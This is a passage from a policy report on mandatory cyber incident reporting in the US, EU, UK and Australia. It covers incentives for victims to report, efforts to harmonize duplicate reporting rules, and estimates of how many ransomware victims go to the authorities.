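Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, built a fuller version of this calculation. Their 2015 workshop paper details an earlier version, with a regulator and two identical companies that represent a whole economy. Each company chooses how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. A breach at one can spread to the other, but a report lets the regulator give advice that makes this less likely. A company gains nothing from its own report, so without enforcement any cost of reporting keeps it silent.

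The regulator therefore audits companies at random and fines those with unreported breaches. A company that reports pays a disclosure cost, D. A silent company pays nothing extra unless the regulator audits it, in which case it pays both D and the fine, S. Reporting becomes worthwhile once the chance of an audit reaches:

D ÷ (D + S)

In the example above, protections would reduce the share of companies the regulator has to audit from about 12 percent ($2 million ÷ $17 million) to about 3 percent ($0.5 million ÷ $15.5 million).

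Auditors cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so some companies are fined for not reporting breaches they didn't know about. The workshop paper assumes that companies miss 20 percent of breaches, based on a study in which the best detection systems caught about 80 percent of attacks.

Laube and Böhme use Germany as an example, which had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the fine, the disclosure cost and the direct damage from a breach were all equal, the regulator would have to audit half of them, or 40,000. By the same formula, a fine ten times as large would cut that to about 7,300 audits. But a company that had simply missed an intruder could then pay a fine ten times the damage from the attack. Such companies would lose the same amount on average under either policy, because fewer would be audited, but those that were audited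 would lose far more.

The workshop paper finds that mandatory reporting makes most sense when breaches spread easily, companies detect them reliably, reporting costs little and the authority uses the information well. Both versions conclude that, even under optimistic assumptions about the benefits, it may be hard to set penalties that leave society better off. Auditing too often can also lead companies to overspend on security.

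These results are theoretical. The workshop model assumes that audits cost the regulator nothing and catch every breach, which makes enforcement look better than it is. On the other hand, it counts fines as a loss to society, although the money only moves to the government, and it ignores the losses of companies' customers. It also assumes that only audits can uncover a hidden breach.

The NIS2 deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and CIRCIA's start when it reasonably believes one has occurred. A company that missed an intruder has therefore not broken the reporting rule, although it may have broken a security rule, so the assumption that companies are penalized for their ignorance fits current laws poorly. To enforce the reporting rule, the regulator must prove what the company's staff knew and when.

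### Making it safer to report

CIRCIA relies mainly on lowering the cost of reporting. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, a report to CISA has several protections:

- Journalists and competitors cannot obtain it through federal, state or local freedom of information laws.
- The company keeps any trade secret protection and legal privilege, the rule that keeps its communications with its lawyers confidential.
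- Nobody can sue the company for filing the report.
- Courts and regulators cannot use the report as evidence, or demand drafts and other documents that the company created solely to prepare it.
- Regulators cannot take enforcement action against the company using information that they obtained solely from the report.

The same protections cover voluntary reports to CISA. The government may still use the reports to prosecute the attackers, respond to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and develop general security rules.

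The word "solely" limits the last protection in the list. A bank must also notify its own regulator under the 36-hour rule, and that regulator can act on what the bank tells it. The protection also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rule by reporting to CISA, so filing a single report for both purposes would save a company work but could expose it to enforcement.

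Australia gives similar protection to ransom payment reports. Officials may not use a report to pursue the business that filed it for civil or regulatory breaches, except breaches of the reporting duty itself, and courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against that business. Officials may still use it to investigate crimes, so a business that fears it broke the law by paying a sanctioned gang still has a reason to stay silent.

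Protections like these could shield negligence, which worried Senator Warner when companies asked for them in 2021. Suppose a water utility never changed the factory password on its pump controls and admits this in its CIRCIA report. Its regulator could not fine it based on the report, and customers who lost water could not use the report in court.

CIRCIA protects only the report, not the facts in it. The utility's logs, emails and maintenance records existed before the report, so a court can still order the utility to hand them over. Customers can still sue over the attack itself, and the proposed duty to preserve evidence for two years might help them by stopping the utility from deleting some of those records. A regulator could also find the password in an ordinary inspection. Without the protection, the utility might never have mentioned the password to anyone.

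This argument is mostly convincing, but an inspector has to know where to look, and the report would have been the best guide. Some negligence will go unpunished as a result. That seems acceptable if the reports help other operators defend themselves, but nobody can test this until the CIRCIA rule takes effect.

### Making silence more expensive

CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report. Under the noncompliance provisions in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, if CISA has reason to believe, from news coverage or other information, that a company has failed to report a reportable incident or ransom payment, it must first ask the company for information. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, CISA's director may subpoena the information. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can take it to court, which can punish it for contempt.

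A company that waits for the subpoena also loses the most valuable protection, because CISA may pass its answers to regulators and prosecutors to use against it. However, an answer to CISA's first request carries the same protections as a report filed on time, so a company could stay silent until CISA asks and still keep them. The proposed rule would also let CISA refer companies for possible exclusion from government contracts, but that matters only to companies that want such contracts.

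CIRCIA would therefore cut the cost of reporting without adding much to the cost of silence. In the example, even the protected operator reports only if it expects silence to cost more than $0.3 million. CISA will have to publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues each year.

NIS2 relies more on fines. For essential entities, each country must allow a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4 percent. An essential electricity company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €40 million. If it had a 5 percent chance of being caught and fined that amount for staying silent, its expected fine would be €2 million.

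NIS2 sets the same maximum fine for failing to secure systems as for failing to report an incident, and it does not bar authorities from using an incident report to investigate poor security. It provides only that "the mere act of notification" must not increase the operator's liability. NIS2 thus makes silence riskier, but a careless operator still has good reason to fear reporting.

Some penalties are too small to affect a victim's decision to report. In South Korea, SK Telecom risked a fine of roughly $20,000 for reporting late. In Australia, the maximum penalty for failing to report a ransom payment was A$99,000 when the duty began, so the country has to rely mainly on protections for companies that report.

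### Giving the victim something back

Under NIS2, the CSIRT or other authority that receives an early warning must reply without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible. The reply must include initial feedback on the incident and, if the operator asks, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT must provide further technical support on request. If the incident looks criminal, the CSIRT or other authority must also give the operator guidance on reporting it to the police.

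Help from a CSIRT is worth more to some operators than to others. A large bank has its own security team and probably a contract with outside investigators, so a CSIRT may have little to add. A small water utility may have nobody else to call. But the CSIRT may know something that neither could find out alone, such as how the same attackers behaved inside another company last week.

DORA guarantees less to financial businesses. Their supervisor must acknowledge each report but can choose whether to give feedback. CIRCIA sets no deadline for CISA to reply to the victim. The table compares the incentives in five regimes.

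| Regime | Limits on using the report against the victim | Main penalty for silence | Reply to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, CIRCIA | Broad, for courts and regulators | Subpoena, then court action | No deadline |
| US, defence clause | Few | Loss of contracts | Not required by the clause |
| EU, NIS2 | Reporting itself cannot increase liability | Fine based on turnover | Within 24 hours where possible |
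| UK, 2018 regulations | Few | Fine of up to £17 million in the worst cases | Optional |
| Australia, ransom payments | Broad, except for criminal investigations | Fine of up to A$99,000 for a company at the start | Not required |

A promise of help is less useful if the authority lacks the staff to keep it. NIS2 sets no penalty for a CSIRT that answers late. An operator that gets only an automatic acknowledgement of its first report will expect little from the next one.

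### When the report is public

The SEC's rule for listed companies gives victims a reason to stay silent, because it is meant to make incidents public. Companies must disclose within four business days on Form 8-K, the public form for announcing major events, though the Attorney General can delay this if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

Publicity about a breach can cost a company far more than the paperwork of reporting it. Laube and Böhme cite a 2004 study by Cavusoglu and colleagues, which found that companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. For a company worth $5 billion, that would be $105 million. The figure is old, and investors may react less now, but even a tenth of that loss would exceed the penalties in most reporting laws.

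Criminals tried to exploit the SEC's disclosure rule before it took effect. In November 2023 a ransomware gang called AlphV said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which sells software to banks and other lenders. AlphV then complained to the SEC that the company had failed to disclose the attack within four business days. Companies did not have to follow the rule until 18 December, so MeridianLink had not broken it. The company said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached its main platforms, and that the attack had caused little disruption.

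When gangs report their own victims, companies that stay silent are more likely to be caught. This should encourage companies to report, but it also gives gangs another threat to use when they demand money. A victim covered by a confidential rule can remove that threat by filing a report that customers and investors never see, but the SEC rule requires the victim to disclose the attack publicly, which is what the gang was threatening to force.

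Five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the Form 8-K requirement, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). They called the disclosures "often premature" and said they did not give investors useful information. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, the banks argue that their confidential reports to regulators already give the government what it needs without revealing to attackers that a company is vulnerable. The drawback, the article notes, is that investors would no longer learn of a serious attack promptly. Confidential reports can replace the SEC rule as a source of warnings, but they do not inform shareholders.

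In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, invited proposals for cutting back company disclosure rules more broadly. The aim was to avoid the disclosure of immaterial information, according to his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. The banks responded in April by asking the SEC to repeal a companion rule on annual cybersecurity disclosures as well. The Form 8-K rule was still in force when American Banker described the campaign in mid-2026. Enforcement may matter as much as the rule's text, and cybersecurity lawyers expected Atkins's SEC to be less aggressive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC*.

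### Encouraging reports that no law requires

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share voluntarily. Under the U.S. Code, that information is also exempt from state and local freedom of information laws, and state regulators generally cannot use it against a company's lawful activities. Federal regulators face a similar limit. The act covers technical information about threats, so a full account of what went wrong inside a company may include much that it does not protect.

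The act expired on 1 October 2025, at the end of the ten-year term Congress had given it. Congress revived it six weeks later until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra, and then extended it until 30 September, according to American Banker. Sources conflict on whether it was in force in December. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) says the protections lapsed in January. But *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) warned on 8 December that the government could learn even less about threats if the law expires, which implies that it was still in force. Geller's account fits better with the extension to September, which Stan does not mention.

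Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected. The harm comes from uncertainty about whether what they share next will be. A company's lawyers may have to review its sharing programme every few months, and their easiest advice is to stop sharing until Congress acts. A lapse would not remove CIRCIA's protections, which are in a separate law with no expiry date.

On 7 December 2026 the White House told regulatory agencies to review their policies immediately and find legal ways to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing". According to Stan, citing Bloomberg, the memorandum gives agencies 12 months and covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring, but companies would remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The News International reports that the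 administration is particularly interested in essential industries such as power, water, health and transport. Officials told Bloomberg they were increasingly worried about attackers using AI.

Protections must do more to encourage voluntary reporting than mandatory reporting, because a company that can choose faces no penalty for silence. In the simple model, it reports only if the help is worth more than the cost. The operator in the example expects help worth $0.2 million and a cost of $2 million, so agencies would have to cut that cost by more than 90% or offer much better help.

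A regulator can promise not to fine a company over an incident it reports voluntarily, but stopping customers or state attorneys general from suing over the same attack would generally take an act of Congress.

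## Why can one incident owe many reports, and can this be fixed?

A company may have to report the same incident several times because each authority has its own rules and usually its own form. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told Congress that 22 federal agencies had 45 incident reporting requirements in force and that seven more had been proposed, according to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*. State breach notification laws and foreign rules add further requirements.

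GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 federal regulations from 27 agencies that require private companies to report cyber incidents, which is no lower than the earlier count. The two totals may not be comparable, because each depends on what is counted as a cyber rule. For instance, GAO left out the FCC's outage rules, although a cyberattack can trigger them.

Neither number measures how many reports one company owes. Fifteen of GAO's 48 regulations apply to finance, but they cover banks, credit unions, stock exchanges, clearing houses and others, so one firm is unlikely to owe fifteen reports. GAO calls the rules only "potentially duplicative". The Congressional Research Service report *Cybersecurity* (2026) compares three DHS rules and finds it unclear how many facilities fall under more than one.

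### One attack on an oil terminal

Some companies must file many reports about a single incident. Suppose an oil terminal in an American port loads ships and runs a critical pipeline. Its shares trade on a stock exchange, and it delivers fuel under a contract that the Defense Department considers critical to military operations. Ransomware stops deliveries, the attackers copy staff records, and the terminal pays the ransom. If CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule were in force, the terminal could owe seven reports.

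| Report | Deadline | What the recipient needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard hotline | Without delay | Protecting the port and its shipping |
| CISA, under TSA's pipeline directive | 24 hours after identifying the incident | Warning other pipelines, and supervision by TSA |
| CISA, CIRCIA incident report | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Warning operators in every sector |
| CISA, CIRCIA ransom payment report | 24 hours after payment | Tracing the money |
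| Defense Department | 72 hours after discovery | Protecting military supplies and information |
| Investors, through the SEC | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material | Valuing the company |
| Staff, under state law | Varies by state | Protecting themselves against fraud |

DHS blamed differences in the rules' definitions, deadlines and triggers, report contents, and submission methods. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules gave no deadline beyond "promptly". Agencies took reports through web forms, portals, secure file transfers and email.

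Many of these differences follow from the purpose of each report. For example, staff whose records the attackers copied need advice on protecting themselves, while CISA needs the address of the attackers' server, and neither piece of information is useful to the other recipient.

GAO has held three panels on how companies experience these requirements. At the first, whose findings GAO published in July 2025, some participants said their staff spent up to 50 percent of their time complying with cybersecurity regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service. That figure is the companies' own, and it covers all cybersecurity rules, not just incident reporting. GAO reported that the second panel, held in September 2025 with seven people from different industries, hoped the CIRCIA rule could help streamline other regulations.

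The third panel met for three hours in July 2026, with two people each from energy, finance and health care. The energy participants named eight federal regulations that they thought duplicated or conflicted with one another. Ampyx Cyber says most of the overlap for an energy company comes from rules written for other sectors or for everyone, which fits the oil terminal's case. The health care participants had the same complaint about CIRCIA, the SEC's rules and the breach rules for medical records.

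GAO chose the participants in this last panel from organisations that had already commented to the government on CIRCIA or harmonization, so they were likely to have complaints. The panels are good evidence of what the overlaps look like, but not of how common they are.

### Four different remedies

Proposals to fix the problem often go under the single name of harmonization, but they would save operators different kinds of work.

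| Remedy | What the operator is spared | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and deadlines | Applying several tests to the same facts | Send several reports |
| Common form | Describing the attack in several formats | Find out who needs the form, and when |
| Single portal | Using several reporting systems | Apply each law's test and meet each deadline |
| Equivalence exception | Sending a second report on the same incident | Check that the exception applies |

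### Why common definitions have stalled

DHS recommended in 2023 that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident and a model deadline of 72 hours. Agencies could shorten the deadline for incidents that disrupted nationally critical functions, and extend it when an incident exposed personal data but did not otherwise affect the business. DHS also wanted agencies to use terms such as "initial report" and "notification" in the same way.

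The Coast Guard and CISA are both part of DHS and both borrowed from the model, but they ended up with different thresholds. The Coast Guard kept the model's references to possible harm, and CISA left them out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Coast Guard declined to use CISA's proposed definition and said that the two sets of reports serve "complementary but distinct operational purposes".

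GAO found that by May 2026 DHS had not reported on the status of its recommendations. A forum where regulators discussed their cybersecurity rules had been inactive since late 2024, and the government paused another harmonization effort in 2025 while it reviewed the underlying policy. The White House published a cyber strategy in March 2026 that promised to streamline regulation, but by July it had not released a plan to do so. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which is responsible for coordinating the work, did not answer GAO's questions.

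Nick Leiserson, a former official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, called harmonizing the reporting rules "a coordination problem inside the government". Agencies write their rules under different laws, and the National Cyber Director can't overrule them. In 2023, DHS asked Congress to remove legal barriers to a common definition of a reportable incident and to give agencies the authority and money to collect the same data.

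A Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would create a harmonization committee led by the National Cyber Director. Its voluntary pilot would need only three to five agencies. Other agencies would have to consult the committee about new rules but could ignore its advice, and the bill does not directly address existing rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could make the committee's guidance binding. Otherwise, the bill would mostly add to the advice already given in the 2023 report.

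The Secretary of Homeland Security could direct CISA, TSA and the Coast Guard to align their definitions without waiting for a new harmonization law, though CISA would still have to stay within CIRCIA's limits. This would be a quicker test of whether the government is serious about harmonization, because agreement among 27 agencies seems unlikely any time soon if one department can't align three of its own rules.

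### Common forms travel better than common rules

A common form requires less change from regulators than common rules would, because each can keep its own threshold and deadline. American electricity companies can already use one form, DOE-417, to meet two reporting duties. DHS proposed a model form for the whole federal government, and CISA used it as a starting point for CIRCIA reports.

A common form also helps the authorities. If one agency receives an email and another a web form, someone has to convert both before anyone can compare them. GAO notes that having several channels gives companies an alternative if an agency's system is down. A common form keeps that advantage, since companies can send it by different routes.

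In the EU, DORA already has standard forms for banks. The European Commission told governments in February 2026 that NIS2 also needed common templates, matched as far as possible to those for DORA and data protection law. Common templates followed in May.

The most ambitious attempt to reduce duplicate reporting is international. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the world's largest economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). FIRE defines a common set of machine-readable fields for reports on cyberattacks and other operational failures. A bank that operates in ten countries could describe an incident once and reuse the answers in each country's report.

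FIRE is voluntary, and each authority decides how much of it to use. That made it easier for countries to accept, but it also means two regulators could adopt FIRE and still ask for different fields at different times. Any field they both used, such as the time of detection, would at least have the same meaning.

### Letting one report count for another

Only the equivalence exception removes a report altogether. Under the U.S. Code, an operator would not have to report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency "substantially similar information" within a "substantially similar timeframe". CISA and the other agency must first sign an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. The exception covers updates only if the other agency's updates also meet these conditions.

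CISA's 2024 proposal did not name any existing rule that would qualify. CISA was still discussing the possibilities with other agencies, and it could hardly judge whether another report was similar before deciding what its own reports would contain. But lawmakers and companies complained that CISA had set the standard so high that few, if any, existing rules could meet it. Representative Andrew Garbarino urged CISA to be more flexible, according to the Congressional Research Service.

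Comparing some existing reporting duties with the proposed CIRCIA report suggests the critics have a point. The judgements in this table are based on a reading of the law's two tests, not on decisions by CISA.

| Existing report | Similar timing? | Similar contents? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' 36-hour notice | Probably | No, because two sentences by telephone can be enough |
| Defence contractors' report | Yes | Perhaps, but the contract clause does not expressly require updates |
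| Electricity form DOE-417 | Yes | Doubtful, because most of it concerns the power supply |
| Telecoms customer-data report | No, because carriers have seven business days | Doubtful, because it concerns customers' data |

A lower standard for accepting other agencies' reports would let companies file fewer reports, but CISA would learn less. If it accepted the banks' notice in place of its own report, it would learn that a bank had an incident but get no technical details that other banks could search for in their own systems. As a compromise, CISA could accept the other agency's report along with a short technical supplement, which would be quicker to write than a full CIRCIA report.

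The exception can excuse a company only from reporting to CISA, so a bank would still have to notify its own regulator. Reports to states or foreign governments do not qualify for it. It also fits awkwardly with TSA's pipeline directive, because the law refers to reports made to "another Federal agency" and companies under the directive already report to CISA. In its Federal Register commentary, CISA says it wants to minimise this kind of duplication, but it leaves existing duties in place.

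A regulator could also accept a copy of a company's CIRCIA report instead of requiring a separate one, but the company would then lose its protection against enforcement based on that report. Congress could extend the protection to shared reports, though regulators would then know about failings that they could not punish on the basis of the report alone.

The agreements will take time, since GAO's count suggests CISA may need around two dozen to cover every agency with an incident reporting rule. Until CISA has an agreement with an agency, companies that report to that agency will also have to report to CISA, so CIRCIA could increase duplication when it first takes effect.

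National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised in late September 2026 that the rule would harmonize incident reporting, according to Federal News Network. The rule can do only part of that, because the exception depends on which agreements other agencies sign. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* notes that CISA plans to list all of these agreements on its website once the rule is final. The number listed will indicate how much reporting has been harmonized.

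### Europe's argument over a single portal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, a portal that ENISA would run. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A company would submit its information once, and the portal would pass it to the right authorities under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and several other laws.

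The Commission gave governments more detail in February 2026, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). ENISA would have 18 months to build the portal after the law took effect. Companies would have to use it from then on, or after 24 months if it was not yet reliable. The portal would cost €6 million to develop, plus €500,000 for each law added later, and need eight staff to maintain. The Commission estimated that a national platform covering only two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up, and more if it was complex. For 27 countries, that is about €4 million to €40 million. The saving from not building national platforms would be smaller, since some countries already have them.

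France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected on 5 March. Their informal paper, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), made three main arguments:

- Victims trust their national CSIRT, which helps them as well as taking their reports, and an EU portal would undermine that relationship.
- A portal holding reports from 27 countries would be an attractive target for attackers, and its failure could disrupt reporting everywhere.
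- Most organisations operate in only one or a few countries, so they would have to adapt to a new system that solved a problem they did not have.

Whether the worry about trust is justified depends on how the portal works. The Commission said authorities would keep their direct contact with victims and existing national platforms could connect to the portal. Luxembourg accepted the idea on roughly those terms. It already has a platform that can handle reports under several laws, and it wanted to keep processing and following up reports as before, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) on 11 March.

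The security objection is harder to dismiss. ENISA had shown that the portal could work without storing reports centrally, which would leave much less for an attacker to steal. But Luxembourg's financial regulator asked how other countries would then see reports on incidents that affected them. If ENISA had to retrieve the reports to share them, it would end up with a central store after all. Even without central storage, the portal could go offline during a crisis, so companies would need another way to report.

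American companies have raised the same fear about sending all reports to one agency. The Congressional Research Service replies that a company's cyber risk exists whether or not it writes a report, but a report can add to that risk. It may describe weaknesses the company hasn't repaired, and an attacker could find it stored with hundreds of others.

The six governments were right that common definitions and deadlines should come first, but their alternative was weak. They proposed a public website, run by ENISA, to tell companies when, where and how to report. It would help a company find the right authority but would not reduce the number of reports it owes. They also praised the existing "operational and efficient national structures", but four months later the Commission took three of the six to court for failing to write NIS2 fully into national law.

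On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position on the package that favours national entry points over a single EU one (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). For a hospital that operates in one country, a national entry point could be almost as convenient as the Commission's portal. A cloud company with customers across Europe would gain less from one, especially if it had to report the same attack in several countries. The European Parliament also has to agree before either version can become law.

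### What a portal can't decide

Suppose ransomware hits a French hospital after a single reporting portal has opened. The hospital enters shared details, such as its name and the date of the attack, only once. But its staff must still decide whether the disruption is severe enough to report under NIS2 and whether the attack has put patients' personal data at risk, which is a separate test under data protection law. They may reach these decisions on different days, and each starts its own reporting deadline.

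In its cost estimates, CISA expected companies to spend far more on reading the CIRCIA rule than on filling in the reports, so a portal would probably save more if it helped with the legal questions. A hospital could enter a few facts, such as how many patients are affected, and the portal could show which laws probably apply and when each report is due.

A portal is also more useful to authorities than to any one company. If every report arrives in the same system and format, an analyst can see that a hospital in Lyon and a port in Rotterdam reported the same server address, without waiting for two agencies to exchange emails.

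### Which differences are worth keeping

Differences between reporting rules are easiest to defend when the recipients use the reports for different purposes. The FCC needs to hear about a telephone outage within hours because people may be unable to call an ambulance. Investors can wait a few days, but they need the information to be made public. The Coast Guard's rules also have to fit international shipping standards, which don't apply to banks.

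Two deadlines for reporting the same attack to the same agency are much harder to defend. CISA would receive the oil terminal's pipeline report within 24 hours and its CIRCIA report within 72, and would use both to warn other operators. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSA's proposed permanent rule also sets a 24-hour deadline, so it would keep that gap. Nobody benefits either when one agency calls a first report a "notification" and another uses that word for something else.

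The terminal could probably file four reports instead of seven. It would still call the Coast Guard immediately, inform investors and write to its staff. A single report to CISA could satisfy the pipeline directive and cover both the attack and the ransom payment, with an extra page for the Defense Department about any military information or deliveries affected.

That extra page would cause a legal problem because the Defense Department may use a contractor's report for any lawful government purpose, while CIRCIA restricts how agencies can use reports made to CISA. A shared report would need rules on which protections apply to each part. Without them, the terminal's lawyers would have good reason to keep sending two reports.

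## Do operators comply, and are the reports useful?

An authority can't calculate a compliance rate from the reports it receives, because it also needs to know how many incidents should have been reported. That total includes incidents that victims hid, misjudged or never noticed.

The UK government's 2022 *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* counted thirteen reportable incidents in 2019 and twelve in 2020, and some of these may not have been cyberattacks. The regulations covered 605 organisations at the time of the review, so authorities received roughly one report a year for every fifty organisations. The low number could mean that serious incidents were rare, the reporting threshold was too high, or operators were ignoring the law.

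The review mainly blamed the reporting threshold, which excluded most of the incidents that threatened essential services. Organisations in the same sectors had informally told the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about far more incidents than they had officially reported to regulators. The government considered the informal figures too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't calculate the gap. The review also found signs that some organisations were reluctant to report for fear of fines, and that regulators were not using their enforcement powers where they should.

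### Why rising totals are hard to interpret

Belgium received 635 incident notifications in 2025, nearly 70 percent more than in 2024, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026). The centre attributes the increase to stricter duties under NIS2 and DORA, better detection, and more pressure from attackers. Because the first two also raise the total, the increase alone doesn't show how much the threat has grown.

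A second measure can help show whether a rise in reports reflects worse failures or more reporting. European telecoms regulators reported a record 188 incidents to ENISA for 2024, but ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025) found no matching rise in the hours of service that users lost. This suggests that companies were reporting more small incidents.

Across critical sectors more broadly, EU countries reported 1,276 incidents in 2024, up 18 percent in a year, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025). The increase may not be a sign of growing danger, as the consultancy suggests, because the EU total depends heavily on how each country collects its reports. Belgium alone recorded half the EU's 2024 total the following year, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of report.

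*Incident Reporting* (2026), by Austria's national response team CERT.at, concludes that ENISA's public incident statistics are not fit for making decisions. It notes that the early years in ENISA's chart seem to contain only telecoms reports, and that other sectors appear from 2020, when reports under the first NIS directive began to arrive. In 2025, malicious acts suddenly overtook system failures as the main cause of incidents. Readers cannot tell from ENISA's figures whether attacks had increased or countries had started to send in different kinds of report. In Austria, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than mandatory ones, so a change in the mix of reports could produce such a shift by itself.

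### What criminals' own records reveal

Investigators sometimes get a better count of victims from the attackers' systems than from victims' reports. In 2022 FBI agents secretly entered the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang that had attacked many American schools and hospitals, and stayed for seven months, which let them compare Hive's victims with those who had come forward. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, estimated that only about 20 percent of the victims had reported a possible problem to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

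Kochman (2023), in *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*, makes clear that this figure was worldwide, so its accuracy depends on how much the FBI knew about reports to police in other countries. It also covers only one gang's victims, few of whom would have had a legal duty to report to the FBI.

Most gangs' records never reach the police, so researchers often turn to leak sites, where gangs name victims and publish files stolen from them. These sites omit many victims because gangs mainly use them to punish those who refuse to pay. When the Avaddon gang shut down in 2021, it released 2,934 decryption keys, each reportedly for a different victim. Its leak site had published data from only 182 victims, or about 6 percent of that number, according to Curated Intelligence's *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (2022).

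Victim counts vary widely, even for a well-known gang. Shostack + Associates' *Lockbit, a study in public health* collected published estimates of the LockBit gang's victims, which ranged from 1,700 to more than 3,000. The FBI then announced that it had 7,000 of the gang's keys. Some of the difference arises because the estimates covered different periods, and each key does not necessarily correspond to a separate victim.

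### Asking the victims

Surveys can include victims who appear in no official record. In the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Help seeking among Australian ransomware victims* (2022), 19 percent of victims had gone to the police or the national cybersecurity centre for help. Of the rest, some thought they could handle the attack themselves or that the authorities could do nothing. Others did not consider it serious or did not know they could report it. The survey covered ordinary computer users, so it is weak evidence of how a power company behaves.

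Survey researchers must also ask what people did, because people are poor at predicting whether they would report an attack. In the Dutch study *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, most people who had never suffered a ransomware attack thought they would contact the police after one, but fewer than a third of actual victims had done so.

### Estimating the victims nobody has counted

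Researchers can use capture–recapture to estimate how many victims are missing from every list. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. With two lists of victims, researchers can check what share of one list also appears on the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority receives 120 ransomware reports in a year and leak sites name 200 victims. Thirty victims are on both lists, so 15 percent of the leak-site victims reported. If all other victims reported at the same rate, the 120 reports are 15 percent of the total, and there were about 800 victims:

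120 × 200 ÷ 30 = 800

The two lists name 290 different victims between them, so another 510 would be on neither.

The estimate is only right if the lists are independent, so that a victim on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. Ransomware lists often aren't, because a victim that pays quietly may stay off both. Suppose that 500 victims refused to pay and 1,500 paid. The gangs published 200 of those who refused and none of those who paid. If 15 percent of those who refused reported the attack, but only 3 percent of those who paid did, there would be 75 reports from the first group and 45 from the second.

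The authority would still see 120 reports and 200 leak-site victims, with about 30 on both lists, so it would still estimate 800 victims and a reporting rate of 15 percent. But there were actually 2,000 victims, and only 6 percent reported.

The estimate can also be too high. Under a duty to report ransom payments, like Australia's, the reports come from victims who paid, and gangs have little reason to publish their names. If only ten of the 120 reporting victims were on leak sites, the formula would give 2,400 victims. False entries on leak sites also inflate the estimate, since an organisation that was never attacked has nothing to report. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency found several such entries in the first half of 2026, according to Inside IT's *Cyber-Meldepflicht beschert dem Bacs Mehrarbeit* (2026).

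To measure compliance with a legal duty, researchers would also have to exclude victims that did not have to report. A leak site may list a furniture shop, which is not critical infrastructure, alongside a hospital, where the attack may have fallen below the reporting threshold.

### How many Dutch companies went to the police?

Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied this method to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. They matched 434 police reports with 69 cases from a large incident response firm and 61 entries from leak sites, and found 477 different attacks. The third list let them account for links between some of the lists, such as those created when investigators persuade clients to go to the police. They also made separate estimates by company size, because large companies are more likely to hire investigators and to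 appear on leak sites.

They estimated 138 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees and 219 on companies with 51 to 250. They considered their estimate of about 2,700 for smaller companies unreliable.

The police had reports of 48 attacks on large companies and 75 on medium ones, about 35 and 34 percent of the estimated totals. The paper's summary gives the shares reported to the police as 41 and 40 percent, but those figures include attacks that appeared on any of the three lists.

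Even those lower figures are uncertain. Given the paper's margin of error, the police's share for large companies could be anywhere from about 27 to 43 percent. Another version of the model, which fitted the data better by one standard measure and worse by another, would reduce the share to about 21 percent for both company sizes. Meurs and colleagues had good reason to reject that version, because the data on small companies seemed to be distorting it. When they left those companies out, the estimates for the others returned to almost exactly the original figures.

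| Evidence | Victims | Share that went to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| FBI estimate from Hive's systems, reported by Axios | Hive's victims worldwide | About 20% |
| Australian Institute of Criminology survey | Computer users | 19% |
| Police lists in Meurs and colleagues | Dutch companies with more than 50 employees | About 34% |
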